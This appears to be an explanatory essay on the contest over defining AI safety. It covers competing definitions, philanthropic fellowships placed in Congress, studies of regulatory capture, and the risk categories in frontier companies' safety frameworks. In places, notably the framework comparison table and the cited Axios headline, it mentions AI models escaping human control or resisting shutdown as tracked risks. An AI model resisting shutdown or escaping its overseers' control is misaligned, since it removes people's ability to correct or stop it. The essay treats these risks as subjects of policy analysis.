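# Who defines AI safety: companies, think tanks, economists and nonprofits in competition

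## The dispute over what AI safety means, and the groups in it

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from AI systems. The term covers engineering research, company policies, government institutes and political campaigns, and the people who use it disagree about which harms it includes. Some are mainly concerned that advanced AI will escape human control or help someone cause mass death. Others care at least as much about the discrimination, fraud and psychological damage that AI systems already cause. Between 2023 and late 2026, AI companies, right-leaning think tanks (libertarian, free-market or conservative), academic economists and advocacy nonprofits each tried to get governments, funders and the public to adopt their own priorities.

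Suppose a chatbot encourages a depressed teenager to harm herself, and another model gives a would-be terrorist usable advice on growing a pathogen. Both are harms from AI, but funding depends on whether both count as failures of *AI safety*. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, has promised to give away $1 billion within a year, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (Beaty, 2026). The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas of work: engineered pandemics, attacks on critical computer systems, human control over AI models, and AI's effect on young people. A child psychologist and a biosecurity laboratory can therefore seek support from the same programme. The pledge also covers effects on jobs and the economy, according to Fortune (2026). Humanity AI, a coalition of ten other foundations with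 $500 million to spend over five years, has a different list. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, describes the members' fields as the arts, labour, democracy, education and security.

The definition of AI safety also affects staffing and law. OpenAI named a co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, to run the foundation's AI resilience work, so one person now oversees grants on both children and pandemics. A company that classifies harm to teenagers as "ethics" and pathogen risks as "safety" needs two teams with separate budgets. A statute that covers only catastrophic risk would require a developer to test its model for weapons advice, but would leave the model's responses to teenagers to the courts or other legislation.

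### Any harm, or only the largest

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broadest answer. On what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This covers both the teenager and the pathogen, as well as research on algorithmic bias, breaches of privacy, misinformation and the use of artists' work without consent. It excludes research on whether a company's power is legitimate, on justice for people already harmed by an AI system, and on using AI to improve political representation, because such research has aims other than preventing or reducing harm.

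Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but then act on a narrower one. They identify two narrower conceptions. The "Catastrophic Conception" restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic risk from future systems. As evidence they cite a 2021 research agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues that emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks", and a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues that describes the AI safety problem as a threat to human survival or a permanent loss of human power. The "Engineering Conception" treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in a built system, estimates how likely each one is and proposes ways to reduce the total risk. This conception excludes work that uses no engineering method, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power,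 or proposals to license large models.

They judge the three concepts by how well each would explain what existing AI safety research has in common and how well it would help reduce harm. Their argument about explanation is strong. Most technical work in the field consists of experiments on present models and has no special tie to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text in its training data, and a definition that separates the two hides this shared cause. They also describe a form of gatekeeping under the Catastrophic Conception. If two papers reported similar experiments, only the one that connected its results to future systems would count as safety research.

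The argument about reducing harm is weaker, because its conclusion partly follows from its assumptions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that a field organised on the Safety Conception ranks projects by the harm they can be expected to prevent, so any rival field that adds a restriction can only do worse. Real funders have no such ranking. They must weigh documented injuries against a disputed probability of extinction, and someone who takes that probability seriously may reply that a neglected danger needs a separate field to get any attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophe would lose its automatic priority but would still come first wherever it has more merit. They suspect that it does not have more merit, but that is a dispute about the size of the risks rather than the definition of AI safety.

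They recommend that research on social and catastrophic harms appear at the same conferences, that AI companies not keep separate ethics and safety teams, that funders accept proposals that never mention catastrophe, and that political discussions of AI safety include experts on both kinds of harm. Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, also takes a broad view of the concept but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about how to organise discussion of it. He argues that wide-ranging summits let participants confuse one kind of risk with another, and that governments should therefore add specialised talks on each.

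Narrower technical definitions can reverse how the Catastrophic Conception classifies harms. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to *unintended* harm in settings without an adversary. Under this definition, a chatbot that hurts a teenager is clearly a safety failure, while a terrorist who extracts weapons advice looks more like a security problem. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation meeting, says that no single concise definition exists and sorts participants' answers into safety with respect to the state of a system, to adversaries and to people.

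Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly work with others in their own camp. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and sorted them by keyword. They report that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two. However, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had published work that matched both sets of keywords. Roytburg and Miller attribute the split to a complaint on each side. Ethics researchers object that a focus on unlikely disasters takes money and talent from people whom AI already harms, while engineers object that calls for "justice" are hard to turn into changes to a model.

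The scope of an official AI safety report can change from one year to the next. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of evidence that governments requested at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. They sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the 2025 edition also addressed bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. They explain that the new edition focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities to complement a United Nations panel with a wider remit. It still covers fraud and non-consensual intimate imagery, so its scope is not limited to future harms.

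### The harms and the groups

Applied to the harms that people argue over, the two main definitions give these results.

| Harm | What people fear | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Human extinction, or permanent loss of human control over the future | Counts | Counts |
| Catastrophic risk | Mass death or very large damage, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or systems that escape control | Counts | Counts |
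| Present-day harms | Discrimination, fraud, surveillance, damage to users' mental health | Counts | Does not count |
| Harm to children | Chatbots that encourage self-harm or unhealthy attachment | Counts | Does not count |
| Job loss | Unemployment, lower wages, greater inequality | Counts | Does not count |
| National security | Hostile use of AI; a rival state that takes the technological lead | Hostile use counts | Only very large attacks count |
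| Loss of innovation | Rules that delay useful products or drive developers abroad | Does not count | Does not count |

The harms in the last row, such as a delayed medicine or a lost technological lead, come from *too little* AI, and neither definition covers them. People who fear these harms most therefore have little to gain from a wider definition of safety. They have more reason to argue that safety rules have drawbacks, or to recast the subject as security.

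The frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, have money, technical staff, the models and unpublished data on how people use them. They also publish a great deal about safety. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) read 75 of these documents from three companies and found that the texts spread responsibility across companies, users and governments without making clear who answers for a failure. This interpretation comes from researchers who hold that safety includes equity and accountability, and a reader with a narrower view might find less missing from the documents.

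Right-leaning think tanks contribute policy analysts and contacts among Republican officials, though conservatives disagree about which AI risks are serious. Economists have methods for measuring employment and growth, and governments already consult them, but AI companies hold much of the usage data economists need. Advocacy nonprofits can offer members, campaigners and witnesses to harm, and they depend on donors. Much of the early money and staff for work on catastrophic risk came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. A nonprofit organised the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction that company heads and leading scientists signed.

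### How money and people reach policymakers

The routes differ in how much the public can see. A grant pays a university, think tank or nonprofit for research or advocacy. A fellowship places a specialist in a government office while an outside funder pays the salary. Companies recruit former officials, and governments recruit from companies. Lobbying is direct contact with legislators or officials to shape a decision, and US federal law requires most professional lobbyists to register and report their clients.

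An ordinary US charity, a 501(c)(3) in the tax code, may not support or oppose candidates, so groups that want to influence elections use other kinds of organization. A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may campaign on policy and, within limits, on elections, without publicly naming its donors. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, but it must name its donors. When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the public filing lists the nonprofit but not its donors.

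### Capture and agenda-setting

None of these routes is improper in itself. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. By this definition, successful lobbying for a good rule is not capture, and neither is a bad rule that a government writes without industry influence. They list 15 mechanisms of influence in five groups.

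| Group | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy, including lobbying; procedural obstruction, such as stalling a standards committee |
| Incentive shaping | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; the "revolving door" between government and industry jobs |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting; information management, such as withholding data; information overload |
| Cultural capture | Group identity; relationship networks; deference to status |
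| Indirect capture | Influence through academics, through private regulators such as auditors, through public relations and through the media |

They took most of the list from social science research on capture in other industries. In January and February 2024 they showed an early version to AI policy experts in 17 interviews and asked what was missing and which mechanisms mattered most at the time. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and a philanthropic foundation, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in nine. Only four singled out donations and gifts as important, but the interviews predate the large AI political funds of the 2026 elections.

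Agenda-setting means influencing which problems decision-makers consider, rather than what they decide about them. Interviewees gave the example of a company holding a workshop for officials on the main harms of AI. They also pointed to companies' own safety policies, which can become the template for regulation before any legislature has debated an alternative. Wei and colleagues caution that such self-regulation is often beneficial.

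Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The larger difficulty is that finding capture requires first deciding what the public interest is, and the interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. Someone who puts preventing extinction first and someone who puts preventing discrimination first could disagree about whether the same law shows capture. The definition of capture also covers only industry, but a foundation that pays for a fellow in a legislator's office or for a university laboratory uses some of the same channels, and it is equally reasonable to ask whose interest the result serves.

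### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for such mechanisms in 100 news articles. Birhane and her laboratory are at Trinity College Dublin, and one of the seven authors is at the University of Edinburgh, which publicised the work. The team compiled its own list of 27 mechanisms in five categories. The list is broader than that of Wei and colleagues and includes breaking existing laws, hyping technology and "ethics washing", a show of concern without meaningful action.

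The researchers drew 25 of the articles in their sample at random from 100 that they had collected in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 articles in the sample as coverage of those events, but the paper describes selecting only the Reuters articles on that basis.

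Two team members coded each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44 and had no match for 35. After settling their differences by discussion, they counted 249 instances, 79 in the hand-collected set and 170 in the Reuters set, and found no capture in 11 Reuters articles. Efforts to shape public debate and evasion of existing law were the most common categories. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15.

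The findings depended strongly on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appears in 40% of the hand-collected articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door in 24% and 5%. The filter for Reuters headlines included the word "antitrust" along with company names, which probably favoured stories about legal disputes. News reports also miss what journalists cannot see, and much lobbying happens in private. Birhane and colleagues state that the study is descriptive and measures neither the extent of capture nor its effect on regulation. Many of their instances would not meet Wei and colleagues' test, since a company that ignores a privacy law does not necessarily influence the people who write the rules.

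The laboratory's funders include the MacArthur Foundation, a member of the Humanity AI coalition. That connection deserves the same notice as a company's grant to an economist, but it has no bearing on whether the coding was sound. The low initial agreement between coders is a better reason for caution, because it suggests that even people who share a codebook and a critical view of the industry often disagree about what counts as capture in a given story.

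## Philanthropy-paid advisers in Congress and the extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading AI companies signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, also signed, along with several hundred other researchers and public figures, including Bill Gates and the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu.

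The statement names no way in which AI might cause extinction, gives no probability and proposes no policy. Its brevity probably helped it attract so many signatures. Two months earlier another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. None of the three company heads signed that letter, but they did sign the May statement, which committed them to nothing specific.

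The 2023 extinction statement does not mention discrimination, fraud, surveillance, lost jobs or harm to children. A short preamble acknowledged that people were discussing many urgent risks from AI, and said the statement aimed to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe ones. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said at the time that societies could manage several risks at once. Critics doubted that legislators could pay attention to them all. They also pointed to the funding for work on extinction risk. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had given the centre $5.2 million in late 2022 and was also paying for advisers in Congress.

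### From a grant to a desk in Washington

Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close links to effective altruism. On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving (2025).

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a fellowship that would train people in policy work and then pay them to work on AI or biosecurity in Washington. Such programmes were already common there. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, for example, had placed scientists in Congress and federal agencies for decades. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy committed $2,869,940 to the first group, according to *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, a grant record from the foundation Good Ventures. The money went to the fellows, some of their hosts and the programme's running costs. Of the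 15 fellows, ten went to think tanks, university centres and other nonprofits. The other five went into government: the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a Senate Commerce subcommittee, the Defense Department, the health department and the federal cybersecurity agency.

Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the project, was a political scientist who had worked at OpenAI for a few months as a contractor. He had then helped to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that Open Philanthropy incubated the programme for one cycle because he had no legal entity of his own at first. In 2022 the programme moved to a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with Zwetsloot as executive director.

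Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile built from tax filings, shows that Horizon took in $11.9 million in 2022, $4.4 million in 2023 and $13.1 million in 2024. Grantable's compilation of the same title lists grants of $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which together exactly equal Horizon's 2022 income. Grantable dates the larger grant to 2023, but the match suggests that Open Philanthropy, Horizon's first patron, and its affiliates supplied all of Horizon's money in its first year.

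The later money is harder to trace. The two largest grants that Grantable lists for 2024, totaling $10.9 million, came from National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts that let people give to charity without being named in the recipient's public filings. Horizon also has donors with no obvious stake in the extinction debate, such as the Maurice Amado Foundation, but their listed gifts are small. An outsider cannot tell from these records whether Horizon has become less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna.

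The selection criteria changed over time. The 2021 announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, listed three: sufficient alignment with the funder's "longtermist interests and priorities", fit for policy work, and some relevant expertise. (Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority.) By August 2022 the wording had softened. An Open Philanthropy document said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's call for its 2027 fellows has no such criterion and lists expertise in a technology and an interest in public service.

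Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* describes what happened after selection for the 2023 group, and the steps have stayed much the same. Most fellows spent ten weeks in part-time training on how government works and how to write for officials. They then had two months to find a host. The programme's staff suggested offices, introduced fellows to hiring managers and coached them for interviews, but the host decided whom to accept. Fellows then worked full time for their hosts for one year, with a possible second, at $105,000 a year. The listed duties of congressional fellows included drafting legislation, preparing hearings and educating members on technology.

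A federal law from 1970, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in government, and press accounts of Horizon cite it as the basis for paying fellows in both Congress and the agencies. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* says that a fellowship must mainly benefit the fellow's education. It also bars fellows from working on issues related to their funder's interest if most of their funding comes from a single company, individual or industry. *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, says that supervisors must report the source and amount of the outside pay. The House Ethics Committee does not count fellows with outside pay as House employees and only recommends that offices hold them to House rules.

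Horizon began with 15 fellows. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 and was preparing 35 more, its largest group so far, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. Its call for the 2027 group, included in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), adds a senior tier that pays at least $190,000 and mentions a separate scheme that places experienced people in executive branch offices as fast as possible. Past hosts include the State and Commerce departments, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank.

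Horizon reports that more than 90% of its former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in "policy and government". An earlier evaluation for donors, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, put the figure at 100% when Horizon had placed just over 50 people. Neither figure shows how many stayed in government, since a job at a think tank also counts as policy work. At TechCongress, another programme that places technologists on Capitol Hill, two-thirds of fellows wanted to stay in Congress in 2023, but just under a third were able to.

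### Politico's investigation

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three main allies on AI legislation of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, were Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI showed at least two fellows attending.

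The fellowship was a small part of the spending that Politico described. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million in two grants, and in the spring of 2023 it gave RAND, a large policy research organisation, more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. That April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to people at the Omidyar Network, a rival philanthropic group. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final. This is the article's clearest evidence that someone in the network promoted a specific policy to Congress, but Alstott was not a Horizon fellow.

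The alleged conflict of interest concerned the funder's ties to two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario.

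Critics connected these ties to licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the leading companies because few others could cope with it. She also said that focusing on existential danger would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would make one attempt at AI law and then lose interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to the arrangement itself, arguing that fellows should not work on matters in which their funder has a policy interest, whatever the fellows themselves believe.

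### Replies from Horizon, the funder and sympathetic readers

Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, did not direct fellows to particular offices and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. For the first group, this is hard to reconcile with the 2021 announcement, which listed alignment with the funder's priorities as its first criterion. But an interest in catastrophic risk is not the same as support for licensing, and the announcement is not evidence of how Horizon chose fellows later. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows had worked on subjects as varied as technology infrastructure in Africa and auditing AI tools for equity. He also said that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policies.

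Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that the 2017 payment to OpenAI was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. Those answers concern personal profit, but Stretton's objection remains, because a donor can have a strong interest in a law without making money from it.

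Levine also disputed the economics, arguing that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and leave alone start-ups with less dangerous systems. Whether he or Raji is right depends on where a law sets the threshold. If only the largest models reach it, small developers face no added cost. A lower threshold would also cover companies trying to catch up, which would find the fixed cost of compliance harder to afford. The two AI companies disagreed about the policy that was supposed to serve them. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed it in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners".

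Some readers in the effective altruism movement thought the article held critics to a lower standard of evidence than defenders and left out years of published argument about how likely an AI catastrophe is. They complained that it followed Levine's economic argument with a flat denial from unnamed experts. Others accepted that it was fair to raise the investments, the board seat and the marriage, even if nobody had steered the fellows for private gain. One reader suspected that other industries' dealings with Congress would look no better under the same scrutiny.

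In December 2023, Politico's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that the AAAS had placed six new AI fellows in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed the scheme to the head of the AAAS over dinner and helped to find the donors. Heinrich and Rounds each took one of these fellows as well as one from Horizon, which also gave the AAAS scheme $150,000. The companies, like Open Philanthropy, said they had no part in choosing or placing the fellows.

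Stretton's description of Horizon as a case of the AI industry inserting staff into Congress fits the AAAS scheme much better. The Senate's rule, however, may cover Horizon and not the AAAS scheme. It applies when one company, individual or industry provides *most* of the funding, and the AAAS scheme's 35% is well short of that. Horizon's first-year income seems to have come entirely from organisations that one couple finances. The rule's wording doesn't settle whether a couple's foundation counts as an "individual", or whether a conviction about extinction counts as an "interest".

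Both articles traced the demand for fellows to a shortage of expertise in Congress, which closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has tight budgets for permanent staff. Zwetsloot said he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary, and that corporate lobbyists can more easily overpower offices without their own experts. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, added that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds up the expertise it lacks.

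None of this reporting traced a clause in a bill to a Horizon fellow. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Heinrich's office said that senior staff always supervised its fellow. Offices have good reason to play down outside influence, so these answers are not conclusive, but the article cited no draft or amendment that contradicted them.

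A later attempt to find such a link was also inconclusive. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One worked for Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China, but so do many national security conservatives. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether its Horizon fellow had helped to shape the bill. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism, and some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. The 2026 campaign against calls to slow AI targeted effective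 altruism again.

### How a community became a field

Fellowships were one part of a longer effort to build a profession around AI risk. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk merged into a single community, with its own ways of recruiting members and deciding what counts as knowledge. It examines the community's career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

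In their account, the activities reinforce one another. A career adviser tells a student that AI risk is among the most important problems to work on. The student learns the arguments on a forum, where established members also post research and forecasts. The forecasts suggest that dangerous systems may arrive soon, which strengthens the case for more recruits and grants. Donors offer prizes for essays and research on questions the community already considers important. Members then take jobs at AI companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring their shared assumptions with them.

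Open Philanthropy's own documents closely match this description. It advertised its first fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum, and for the next round it directed applicants to guides from 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity in the same movement. In the first announcement, Open Philanthropy said it expected some fellows to move later to technology companies or effective altruist organisations, and it welcomed this because it wanted "translators" who could move between communities.

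Ahmed and colleagues explain how a small group came to supply so many of the people who speak about AI safety, but they do not show that the group is wrong. Public health and climate science also grew through grants, training schemes and shared convictions, and a forecast of catastrophe should be judged on its evidence. Their account is a reason to check how independent the experts are, because ten specialists who learned the same arguments in the same places provide less confirmation than ten who reached a conclusion separately.

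### Does talk of extinction distract from present-day harms?

Raji and Venkatasubramanian complained mainly that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, call this the "distraction hypothesis". They tested it on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in the journal PNAS.

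Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, some read headlines about its immediate effects on society, and others read headlines about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how concerned they were about different risks. If the hypothesis were true, people who had just read about catastrophe should have worried less about harms such as bias and misinformation.

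The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. In every condition, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that one fear pushes out another. It also supports what Hendrycks said when the extinction statement came out.

Someone answering a survey can be very worried about two things at once, but a Senate committee that spends a morning on engineered pathogens cannot spend the same morning on biased hiring software. Venkatasubramanian's fear was about this limit on legislators' time. Reading a few headlines is also a much weaker influence than working with a colleague who briefs a senator for a year and helps decide which proposals reach the drafting stage. Such a colleague could change which bills get written without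 changing the senator's opinions.

Alarm about extinction may also have increased Congress's attention to AI by leading senators to hold hearings that they would not otherwise have held, and critics gained a platform too. Raji attended a Senate forum on AI in September 2023. That month Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji considered that alliance far weaker in money and organisation than Open Philanthropy's network, and the grants to RAND and CSET alone make her judgement plausible. But the gap in resources doesn't show how much attention was lost. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the hearings, staff hours and bills of offices that took fellows with those of similar offices that did not. Even then the result would be hard to interpret, because an office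 that asks for an AI fellow probably already cares more about AI.

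## The risks that AI companies list in their own safety frameworks

Frontier AI companies decide for themselves which harms deserve their strictest precautions. They publish these decisions in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped develop the idea. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked on the idea with METR, explains that the original aim was to give a company's staff a reason to build certain protections in time, by having the company declare a capability unsafe without them.

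Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, names a domain of risk, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and sets a threshold for it. A model crosses the threshold for these weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Staff test each new frontier model before its first outside release, and they set a lower alert level so that a later version does not cross the threshold between tests. If a model does cross it, Google promises to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft, add safeguards against misuse and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides on release.

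A risk that is not on the list triggers none of this. The company may still study the risk and forbid related uses in its terms of use, but outsiders have no threshold or promise to hold the company to.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of the two levels in its framework, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the evidence about Astra and a separate incident involving the company Hugging Face had made OpenAI's work on monitoring and containing models during training more urgent. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had warned that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical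 capabilities.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reasoning that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

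Anthropic still commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if there is strong evidence that all competitors at the same level have contained the risk. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. According to AiNews, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google considers what other public models can already do when it judges how much risk its own would add.

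GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than making a commitment Anthropic would not keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

### What the three lists cover

The table compares the voluntary frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older than the other two, but OpenAI was still applying it in August 2026.

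| Risk | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | No threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Threshold |
| AI that automates AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Two thresholds |
| Models that escape human control | Research only | Threshold | Lower-level threshold |
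| Persuasion and manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | No threshold | Exploratory threshold |
| Discrimination, harm to children, job loss | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Anthropic's column has a surprising gap for cyberattacks. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes reports that an Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed, and links the resulting alarm to a White House order on early government access to models. In June 2026 Anthropic asked governments to regulate four catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it meets wider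 legal duties in separate documents. It may well test for cyber capability, but outsiders cannot learn from the policy what result would oblige it to act.

All three companies choose to leave out most present-day harms, though a safety framework can cover them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a minority of frameworks across the industry address unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation.

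### Persuasion: one company drops it, another adds it

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. It removed persuasion in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not fit the new framework, and said it would address it through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

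By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold on 22 September 2025 for "harmful manipulation", meaning models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". It reasoned that such misuse could plausibly cause large-scale harm. A representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said the company had developed new tests for the capability, including some with human participants.

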